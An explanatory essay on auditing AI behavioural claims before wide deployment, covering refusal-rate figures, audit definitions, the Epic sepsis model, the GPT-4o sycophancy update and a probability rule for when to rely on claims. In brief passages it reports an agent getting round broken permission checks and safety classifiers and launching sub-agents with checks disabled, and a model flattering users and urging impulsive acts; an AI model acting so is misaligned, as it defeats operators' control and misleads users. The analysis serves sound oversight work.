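# Auditing claims about AI behaviour before large-scale deployment, and when it is rational to trust them

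## What a behavioural claim is and what it means to audit one

A behavioural claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does or does not do, under stated conditions and at a stated rate. The developer, the company that builds the system, usually makes the claim first. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, may be the same company or one of its customers, and often passes the claim on to others. Auditing a behavioural claim means systematically examining evidence to determine whether the claim is accurate.

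Some of these claims concern what a chatbot will refuse to do. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with a system card, the report on properties and risks that developers commonly publish alongside a new model. For the refusal figures in the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and measured the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm. The share was 99.53% on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, and 94.67% through the interface that outside programmers use, which lacks the instructions that claude.ai adds. These figures are not strictly refusal rates, because in some of the failures the model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. For instance, it would not name an injection dose but described how to make an injection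 safer.

Other claims are that an agent, an AI system that can take actions such as editing files or running programs, stays within the limits its operator sets. When Anthropic monitored use of the new model inside the company, it found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks or around safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), and very rare cases in which it launched further agents with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic reports that all of these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

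Medicine has an older and stricter kind of behavioural claim. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause. A 2022 filing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), summarised by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that a later version flagged 87.69% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.07% of patients without it (its specificity). The conditions attached to these figures come from the original application. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* allows health care providers to use the software on adults who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. The filing does not support any figure for children or for patients already under treatment.

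Product pages tend to make looser claims. When Anthropic announced the previous pair of models in June 2026, it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour (such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse) as low and similar to that of an earlier model. It inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the two share one underlying model. A buyer can do little with "low" without knowing how the company measured it, and the page refers readers to the system card for that information.

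The people who act on such statements can seldom test them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, investors, insurers and policymakers among them. It describes how these groups receive evidence from developers, who have inside access but also a stake in the result, and from outside assessors, who may have no stake but often lack the access that a proper assessment needs.

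### Why these claims rest on tests

Someone who wants to know whether a conventional program ever deletes files can search its code for the instruction that deletes them. A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and agents, has no such instruction to search for.

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is roughly a word or part of one. The surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The computation is arithmetic with numbers called weights, of which large models have many billions. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. A second stage, post-training,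 adjusts the same weights so that the model behaves as an assistant, for example by reinforcing answers that graders prefer. Anthropic says it pretrained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on web text, other public and private datasets and text from other models, then post-trained them towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

When a developer trains a model to refuse to help a poisoner, the training makes many small changes across the model's weights. The code that runs the model would be the same if the developer had trained the model to comply.

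A prompt is the text that a user or a program sends to the model. As the model processes a prompt, it produces long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Anyone who has the model's files can read both precisely, but nobody has a dependable way to translate those numbers into a statement such as "this model will refuse". *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists this opacity among the main technical barriers to auditing and notes that it grows with the complexity of the model.

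Developers and auditors test behavioural claims by writing prompts, running them and grading the answers. The software picks tokens partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with the same prompt on the next. This is one reason an honest claim is usually a rate. A test also covers only the prompts in it, and the public will send others.

The model is also only one part of what people use. Most products put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the deployer, before the user's input, and many add classifiers that can block a request or an answer. An agent also needs software that gives the model a list of tools, runs the tools it requests, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again until the task is done. This software should check permissions after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. Whether an agent stays within its permissions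 therefore depends on both what the model requests and what the software allows.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a statement about what "the model" refuses is not enough to establish what either product refuses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Instructions also affect refusals. The two refusal figures for version 5.1 come from the same weights, but the failure rate was 0.47% with claude.ai's instructions and 5.33% without them. Both tests left out the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

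### Evaluation, verification, audit and auditability

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Sending a model several thousand harmful prompts and grading the answers is an evaluation. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An outsider who went through Anthropic's prompts, logs and grading to see whether 94.67% was the right figure would be doing verification.

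The same paper defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. A reported refusal rate of 94.67% may be accurate and still fall short of a standard that requires 99%, and a developer that promises very little will pass any check of its promises. This is a good reason to include both tasks in what the paper calls frontier AI auditing, where "frontier" refers to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. In such an audit, third parties use non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. How much confidence the result deserves varies from audit to audit, and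 the paper proposes four grades for it, called AI Assurance Levels.

Verma and colleagues define an audit in nearly the same terms, but they also require independence. They then describe internal audits, which a company's own team carries out and which outsiders tend not to find credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. An internal audit would hardly count as an audit under a strict reading of their definition. Using the word for internal audits too is more practical, provided that anyone who cites an audit also says who did it.

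Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system, together with the processes by which people develop, test, deploy and maintain it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. It depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system reaches its outputs. Both help an auditor, but an audit can go ahead without them. One of their examples is the news organisation ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, software that US courts have used to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. The vendor kept its formula secret, but the journalists were able to get the scores and later arrest records, and they reported racial bias after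 comparing the two. A developer who keeps no logs can prevent that kind of check, however much else it publishes.

An audit also depends heavily on how much of the system the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token or the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the activations and the training data. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluations today have only black-box access.

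### From principles to verifiable claims

The demand that AI developers make claims others can check took shape around 2020. By then many technology companies had published ethical principles for AI, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little way of telling whether companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compared the situation with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, law and institutions far more than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and was written by people from AI companies, universities and research institutes. Its planned subject was trust in AI development generally, later narrowed to verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be falsifiable and whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and argument. Brundage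 and colleagues expected that most claims about AI could only be shown to be likely or unlikely, and they distinguished this kind of checking from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof.

Nearly all the examples in that report concern the company's conduct rather than how a system behaves. They range from "The cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure" to a promise to act, broadly, in line with society's interests. It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the promise. The report's ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware, and the first is to set up a task force to study how third-party audits of AI systems might work and who would pay for them.

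Since 2020, the claims themselves have progressed from statements of principle to measurements such as refusal rates with error margins. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, presents much of its case as numbered claims, including that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and divides several of them into subclaims that the company defends separately. The 2020 paper recommended a similar approach, borrowed from nuclear and aviation safety, where engineers break a large claim into parts and attach evidence to each.

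Developers now publish many claims that are precise enough to be wrong, but checking has progressed more slowly, and outsiders can test rather few of them. Brundage and colleagues (2026) report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings.

### Whether a claim is true, checkable and reasonable to rely on

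Discussions of "trustworthy AI" tend to conflate whether a claim is true, whether anyone can check it, and whether a particular person is justified in relying on it. These questions can have different answers for the same claim. Relying on a claim means acting on the expectation that the system will behave as claimed.

The figure of fewer than 0.01% for agents that got round their limits may well be right. But it rests on records of use inside Anthropic, so outsiders cannot confirm or refute it unless the company lets them read those records. Even Anthropic's staff know only how many cases their monitoring caught, which may differ from how many occurred.

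The refusal figures are easier to investigate. Anyone with a developer account could write harmful prompts, send them and grade the replies. But without Anthropic's own prompts and grading rules, they could only estimate something close to the published figures, not check the figures themselves.

Whether it is justified to rely on a claim depends on who is relying on it and for what. Suppose a small company builds a homework helper on Fable 5.1 through the API, writes no safety instructions, and relies on the 99.53% figure. The figure may be true, and an auditor with the right access could confirm it. The company is still not justified in relying on it, because it describes the model with claude.ai's instructions in place. The homework helper runs without them, so 94.67% is the more relevant figure.

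A clinic that uses IDx-DR on the patients described in the FDA's decision is in a much better position, even though it has tested nothing itself, because the product has been through a clinical trial and a regulator's review. The clinic could still be wrong. The 2022 sensitivity figure of 87.69% comes from a re-analysis of that trial, which included about 200 patients with the disease, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 82.24% to 91.95%. If a larger study later put the true value at 80%, the clinic would have had good reason to rely on a claim that was false. Even if 87.69% is correct, the software misses about one in eight patients who have the disease. Relying on the claim sensibly includes planning for those patients, for instance by repeating the screening at regular intervals.

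Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance of this kind. The 2020 report has a more modest aim, which is that confidence in a claim should be proportional to the available evidence. It raises the concern that where people cannot check claims about AI, some will believe all of them and others none, leading to overuse of AI in some places and underuse in others.

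## Why check before a system is widely used

The arguments for checking claims about an AI system before release concern control, shared failure, irreversible harm and buyers who cannot judge quality. The strength of each argument depends on the system. The alternative is for the developer to release the system and let users discover whether the claims hold, which would cost less than an audit and would test the system on real work.

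### Control gets harder with use

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy for its makers to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what they should change. By the time the harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells one of Collingridge's examples, the car. In 1908 the car was still easy to redesign, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. The pollution is now obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that it is hard to change.

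A company can replace a model on its own servers overnight, but by then customers have built their work around the old one. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by June 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

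Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

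In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well under that definition by picking out patients whom staff already suspect of having sepsis. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition had little clinical use. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports his explanation. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, 62% before they met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

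Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold, that hospitals need to tune the model before use, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The study does include those 183 patients. But the AUC covers every possible threshold, so choosing a different one would not have raised it, and with a higher threshold the model would have missed at least as many cases.

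A weak predictor may still be useful. In 2019 the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care, either alone or with Epic's warnings and a notice to a pharmacist. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 without. Patients in the warning group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the model and the pharmacist together, so its results don't show how much the model contributed.

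Epic released a second version in 2022, which it had begun work on before the Michigan study appeared. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. False alarms remained common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

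More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the study that criticised it. The researchers wanted to run both versions with the scores hidden from staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Meanwhile, 731 hospitals had adopted the second version before anyone published a test of it across several outside health systems.

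Control had become slow, much as Collingridge predicted, but the early ignorance was avoidable. The Michigan researchers needed only the model's scores and the patients' records, which a hospital could have collected before turning on any alerts. Croy similarly argues against Collingridge that prediction comes in degrees, and that for many technologies people can foresee some of the consequences in time to act. An early check is most useful in these cases, where prediction is possible but incomplete.

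Breast cancer screening offers a contrast. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard practice or to AI-supported screening, in which software helped to spot cancers and determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from more false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* cites earlier results in which AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

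The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are discovered before the next round or within two years of the last one. Merely finding more harmless tumours would not lower this rate. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did.

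These tools are different and address different diseases, so the comparison cannot prove that early testing produces better software, but it does illustrate how much more a buyer can learn from it. The Swedish researchers compared whole ways of working, including both software and radiologists, on an outcome that matters to patients. They had to wait until January 2026 to publish the result, and the case for delaying deployment has to account for that wait.

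### One fault in every copy

Suppose 1,000 organisations each use an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious hidden defect. If the systems are unrelated, about ten organisations will be affected, and it is extremely unlikely that as many as 30 will be. If they all use the same system, there is a 99% chance that none will be affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases.

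Sharing a model makes failures more likely to happen together, though it does not by itself raise their expected number. Simultaneous failures are worse when the victims would have depended on one another for help, or when one insurer must pay every claim. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) formalizes this point for fleets of AI agents. Adding agents averages out their separate errors, but under any standard ("coherent") measure of risk, it does not reduce the risk from a bad model update that affects every agent.

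Buying from several developers may prevent shared failures less than one would hope. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents use 23 models to write 48 programs to one specification. Many of the programs shared failures. However, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether products built on a shared model treat the same people badly. Much depended on how developers had adapted the model.

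Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people exaggerate the danger. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, anyone it rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people will go without one whichever algorithms employers use. This is convincing for hiring, but the number of missed infections or wrongly deleted files isn't fixed. They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. The same holds for auditing in general, because one audit of a shared system can protect all 1,000 organisations, whereas unrelated systems would need 1,000 audits.

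OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of check that the update had passed. The company ran test sets on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in a live comparison with the old one. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty,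 but none of the tests it required before release measured this. Some staff testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the test scores were good and the trial users liked it.

The user trial was particularly unsuited to finding this fault. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now thinks may have encouraged flattery, and the trial also used ratings of this kind. People who enjoy being flattered would have rated the flattery well in both training and the trial. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

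### Harm that cannot be undone

OpenAI could withdraw the update because it ran the model on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that option. Anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. If an auditor finds a dangerous fault a month after release, the company can publish a warning and a corrected version, but people can ignore both.

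Wrongly withholding a model's weights is easier to correct than wrongly publishing them, because the developer can still release them later but cannot take them back once they are public. That is a reason to wait only if the developer will use the time to test the model and is likely to learn something from the tests.

Harm can also be irreversible even when the release is not. If a patient dies because hospital staff had come to rely on a sepsis alert, switching off the alert, which takes minutes, does not undo the death. Waiting can cause irreversible harm too, since people may die for lack of a tool that works. Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for checking most when the possible harm from release is much greater than the harm from a short delay.

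### Buyers who cannot tell good claims from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how hidden quality can ruin a market. His example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer does not. The same could happen with AI products. Suppose half of those on sale are worth $100,000 to a hospital and cost $70,000 to supply, and the other half are worth $20,000 and cost $10,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. At that price the suppliers of good products lose money and leave. Hospitals then realise that only poor products remain and offer no more than $20,000. The good products go unsold, even though both hospitals and suppliers would have gained from trading them.

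In *Machine learning models and the market for lemons*, Wheeler (2023) argues that sellers of predictive models are especially prone to this because buyers often have no easy way to evaluate the models. Epic's customers were in much the same position.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people behave when some of the AI systems on offer are lemons, or low-quality systems. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten systems. With no information about quality, they used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Many kept choosing systems that made their results worse, whereas the buyers in Akerlof's model protect themselves by paying less or leaving the market.

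Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its training data, helped them avoid the lemons (low-quality systems) enough to offset a doubling in their number. Participants given full information about accuracy and data still used the systems too little. They delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they could have.

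Erlei and colleagues note that sellers tend to publish favourable results and withhold the others, although one would expect good sellers to prove their quality if they could do so cheaply, leaving buyers to draw their own conclusions about the rest. Outside checks can correct this selective reporting, as hygiene grades have for restaurants, but sellers adapt to those too. When US authorities published report cards on health care providers, some providers responded by avoiding risky patients. A check before release helps buyers only if its result reaches them in a form they can use and they have reason to believe the checker, whom the seller may be paying.

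### Delay, surprises and liability

Postponing a useful sepsis alert can lead to deaths, but nobody yet knows whether the alert is useful. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Croy argues that when a problem is urgent, it can be reasonable to accept a technology that will be harder to correct.

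To weigh the two risks with invented numbers, suppose that a good alert system would save ten lives a month and a bad one would cause ten deaths a month, that a reliable check takes five months, and that without it a bad system would stay in use for two years. Checking first loses 50 lives if the system is good, while releasing first loses 240 if it is bad, so checking first is better if the chance that the system is bad exceeds about 17%. If staff would notice a bad system within a month, releasing first would lose only ten lives, and checking first would be better only if that chance exceeded about 83%.

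There are also ways to reduce the harm from delay. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group of Dutta and colleagues, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 patient visits over five and a half months in 2024, before deciding whether to use it. The AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis that the model had learned from, and 0.85 and 0.94 on two others. It fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. A randomised trial can deliver benefits while it runs, since one group receives the system. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, MetroHealth ended its trial early and turned the warnings on for everyone.

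NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) reports two further worries about compulsory checks from a US government consultation. Large companies can afford a licensing process more easily than small ones, and a slow process could delay corrections to products already in use. These are good reasons to limit compulsory checks to high-risk systems, but they don't affect whether a buyer should ask for evidence.

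Checks before release can't catch every failure. No set of tests will anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people do, and very rare failures may need more tests than anyone can run. This is a reason to keep watching after release, and perhaps to release in stages, but it doesn't excuse missing failures that tests could have found. Epic's problem was visible in ordinary hospital records. GPT-4o's flattery became clear in real use, but OpenAI could have tested for it, and its own staff had noticed something wrong.

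Finally, if the matter were left to the courts, a developer that expected to pay for the harm it caused would have a reason to run the right checks without being told to. This works best when victims know they have been harmed, can prove the cause, and can collect damages. The family of a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed may not know that a model was involved, and would struggle to prove that a better one would have saved him. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI companies' secrecy about safety measures and testing makes liability hard to establish. Damages for a very large harm could also exceed everything the company owns, and the threat of damages beyond that point adds no deterrent. Insurance can help, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns insurers that many AI deployments could fail at once. An insurer worried about this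 has good reason to ask for an audit before it sells the policy, in which case liability leads to early checking rather than replacing it.

### When checking afterwards is enough

Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. In Croy's quotation, these are decisions where "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and where its costs are small and easy to remove. By this test, a developer may reasonably release a system first and check it later if each failure would do only small, reversible harm and someone would probably notice it soon.

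How long a fault takes to notice often matters most. An assistant that is used 10 million times a day and fails once in 10,000 uses will fail 1,000 times a day. If the developer notices and fixes the fault in four days, it will have caused 4,000 failures. If that takes three years, it will have caused more than a million. Either number may be tolerable if each failure is a clumsy sentence in a draft email, but even 4,000 is too many if each is a deleted folder with no backup.

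The GPT-4o update met two of the conditions, because OpenAI noticed the fault within days and could restore the old version. The harm was probably trivial for most users, but some were asking for advice about their health or their closest relationships. The sepsis model was easy to switch off, but it failed the test because its errors were hard to see, since staff who receive no alert have no sign that one was due.

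Croy's main criticism of Collingridge applies here too. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. So even a developer that intends to check after release must first estimate the worst plausible failure, decide who would notice it and how, and make sure that it can withdraw the system.

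## What makes it rational to rely on a claim

Relying on a claim about an AI system is a kind of bet. A company that lets an agent tidy its shared folders saves staff time if the agent deletes only what it should, and loses work if the agent deletes anything else. The sociologist James Coleman analysed trust between people as this kind of bet in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), and his rule for when to place it works equally well for machines.

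Let p be the probability that the claim holds, G the gain from relying on it if it does, and L the loss from relying on it if it does not. Someone who cares only about the average result should rely on the claim when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

The right-hand side multiplies out to L − p × L. Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (G + L) > L, and dividing by G + L gives the threshold:

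p > L / (G + L)

If the loss would be as large as the gain, the threshold is 0.5, so the claim only has to be more likely true than false. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9, and at 999 times it is 0.999.

Coleman's *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* gives the example of a Norwegian shipowner who phones a London banker because an Amsterdam shipyard will not release his ship without £200,000. The banker arranges the payment within minutes, without a contract. He stands to lose £200,000 and to gain some future business. If that business is worth £10,000, he needs to be more than 95% sure that his client will repay him.

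Behavioural claims are usually rates, and the rate is easy to confuse with p. Suppose a developer claims that its agent wrongly deletes a folder in one task out of 10,000. The p in the rule is the probability that this claim is true, which may be far below 99.99%. The failures expected at the claimed rate belong in G. Suppose the agent will do 10,000 tasks worth $2 each, and a lost folder costs $5,000. At the claimed rate, the company expects to lose one folder and gain $15,000 overall. If the true rate is one in 1,000, it expects to lose ten folders and $30,000 overall. If these are the only two possibilities, the threshold is 30,000 / 45,000, and the company should use the agent if it is more than about 67% confident in the claim.

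### What the rule leaves out

In Coleman's rule, L is the loss to whoever makes the decision. A deployer that would gain $100,000 if a claim holds and lose $100,000 if it fails has a threshold of 0.5. If the failure would also cost its customers $800,000, including their loss raises L to $900,000 and the threshold to 0.9. Even then, a large enough gain for the deployer can outweigh any harm to people who gain nothing and never agreed to the risk. Economists who treat trust as a calculation usually assume that people can decline it, as Furlong explains in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, but a patient can't decline if the hospital scores everyone it admits.

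People in that position can also have good reason to distrust a system that works exactly as claimed. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a program that predicts illness. Independent agencies have certified the program, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer may accept that the certificate is accurate and still object to how the insurer uses the scores, and raising p does not address that objection.

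The basic rule also compares relying now with never relying, although buyers can often wait for more evidence. Suppose a claim has p = 0.95, a gain of $10,000 and a loss of $90,000. Relying on it now has an expected value of $9,500 − $4,500 = $5,000, so the rule favours it. A perfect check would preserve the expected gain of $9,500 and remove the expected loss of $4,500. Any such check that costs less than $4,500, including the cost of delay, is therefore better than relying immediately. Real checks are imperfect and so worth less. Coleman recognised that people seek information to move their estimate of p well clear of the threshold in either direction.

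Finally, Coleman assumed someone with no aversion to risk, which is a poor assumption when a loss would be ruinous. Suppose a company has $1 million in reserves and a system that would earn it $100,000 with a probability of 95% and otherwise lose it $1.5 million. The threshold is about 0.94 and the expected gain is $20,000, so under the rule the company should rely on the system. But a single failure would bankrupt it, and if it made ten such bets on unrelated systems, the chance of at least one failure would be 40%. It would do better to rule out every option whose probability of ruin exceeds a set limit, then apply the rule to the rest.

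Reducing the potential loss, L, is often easier than raising p, the probability that the claim is true. Coleman also describes a farmer who helped a stranger whose hay baler had broken. The farmer brought his own baler and drove it himself, which kept the risk of damage low. A company can similarly limit its losses by keeping backups or denying an AI agent permission to delete anything. If this cuts the potential loss from nine times the potential gain to an amount equal to it, the minimum p that justifies relying on the claim falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

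The rule is only as good as the numbers people put into it. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes persuade newcomers to see the drawbacks of recruiting friends and family as benefits. The newcomers then reason correctly from the wrong values. A software vendor can mislead a buyer in a similar way by inflating the buyer's estimate of p, so the buyer also needs to know what makes that estimate reasonable. Most of the philosophical work on trust in AI is relevant to this question, although much of it starts from a dispute about the word "trust".

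### Whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it

People rely on the weather to stay mild and on the corner shop to be open. Simion and Kelp (2023) write in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that most philosophers think trust involves reliance plus something more, but disagree about what that is.

For Annette Baier, trusting someone differs from merely relying on them because it means depending on their goodwill. If a friend forgets to feed your cat because she never cared about it, you may feel betrayed, whereas a jammed automatic feeder is merely annoying. For the political theorist Russell Hardin, I trust you if I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, such as wanting our relationship to continue. On either view, people can rely on a machine that has no goodwill or interests, but they can't trust it.

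These views have some practical force, because motives help us predict what people will do in unforeseen situations. A friend who cares about the cat will probably call a vet if it falls ill, even if you never discussed it. The machine's record of successful feeding gives no assurance that it would get help.

One reply is that we seldom look into even people's motives before trusting them. Simion and Kelp quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn as saying that we are often "content to trust without knowing much about the psychology" of the other party. In a later paper, *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kelp and Simion add that people ordinarily talk of trusting a new, well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old one. Anyone who thinks trust in machines is impossible must explain why this way of talking is mistaken.

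Kelp and Simion also offer a different account of betrayal, using an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them to you, so if he brings none you could be disappointed but not betrayed. They conclude that trust goes with expecting someone to do what they ought to do, rather than with predicting what they will probably do. If an AI system ought to do certain things, people can trust it in this sense.

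Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, rejects this use of the word. He criticises an expert group appointed by the European Commission for wanting people to have a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan argues that AI lacks the emotions that some accounts of trust require and cannot bear the responsibility that others require. AI does satisfy the "rational" account, which treats trust as a calculation like Coleman's, but he considers that mere reliance. He concludes that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people, makes machines seem human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them.

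The first two concerns seem overstated, since people have long spoken of trustworthy data and trusty swords without imagining that either has feelings. The concern about responsibility is more serious. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its developer can deflect blame by saying "the AI betrayed our trust". Fei Song, one of the critics whom Kelp and Simion answer, suggests placing trust in the whole network of people and machines, provided that the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that such a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every part works well.

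A buyer can use Coleman's rule without settling this dispute, because the rule requires only p, G and L. But the dispute does clarify that an audit of a system's behaviour leaves open whether the developer has goodwill, or an interest in keeping its promises. The answer matters most for behaviour the tests don't cover.

### Trust that depends on how good the system is

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust in AI narrowly in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. A person trusts a model if she believes that it can keep to a particular contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, so trust requires that she have something to lose. A contract here is any behaviour, stated or implied, that people expect of the model, so a behavioural claim can serve as one.

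A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust in the model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model better or worse at keeping the contract would change how much the person trusts it.

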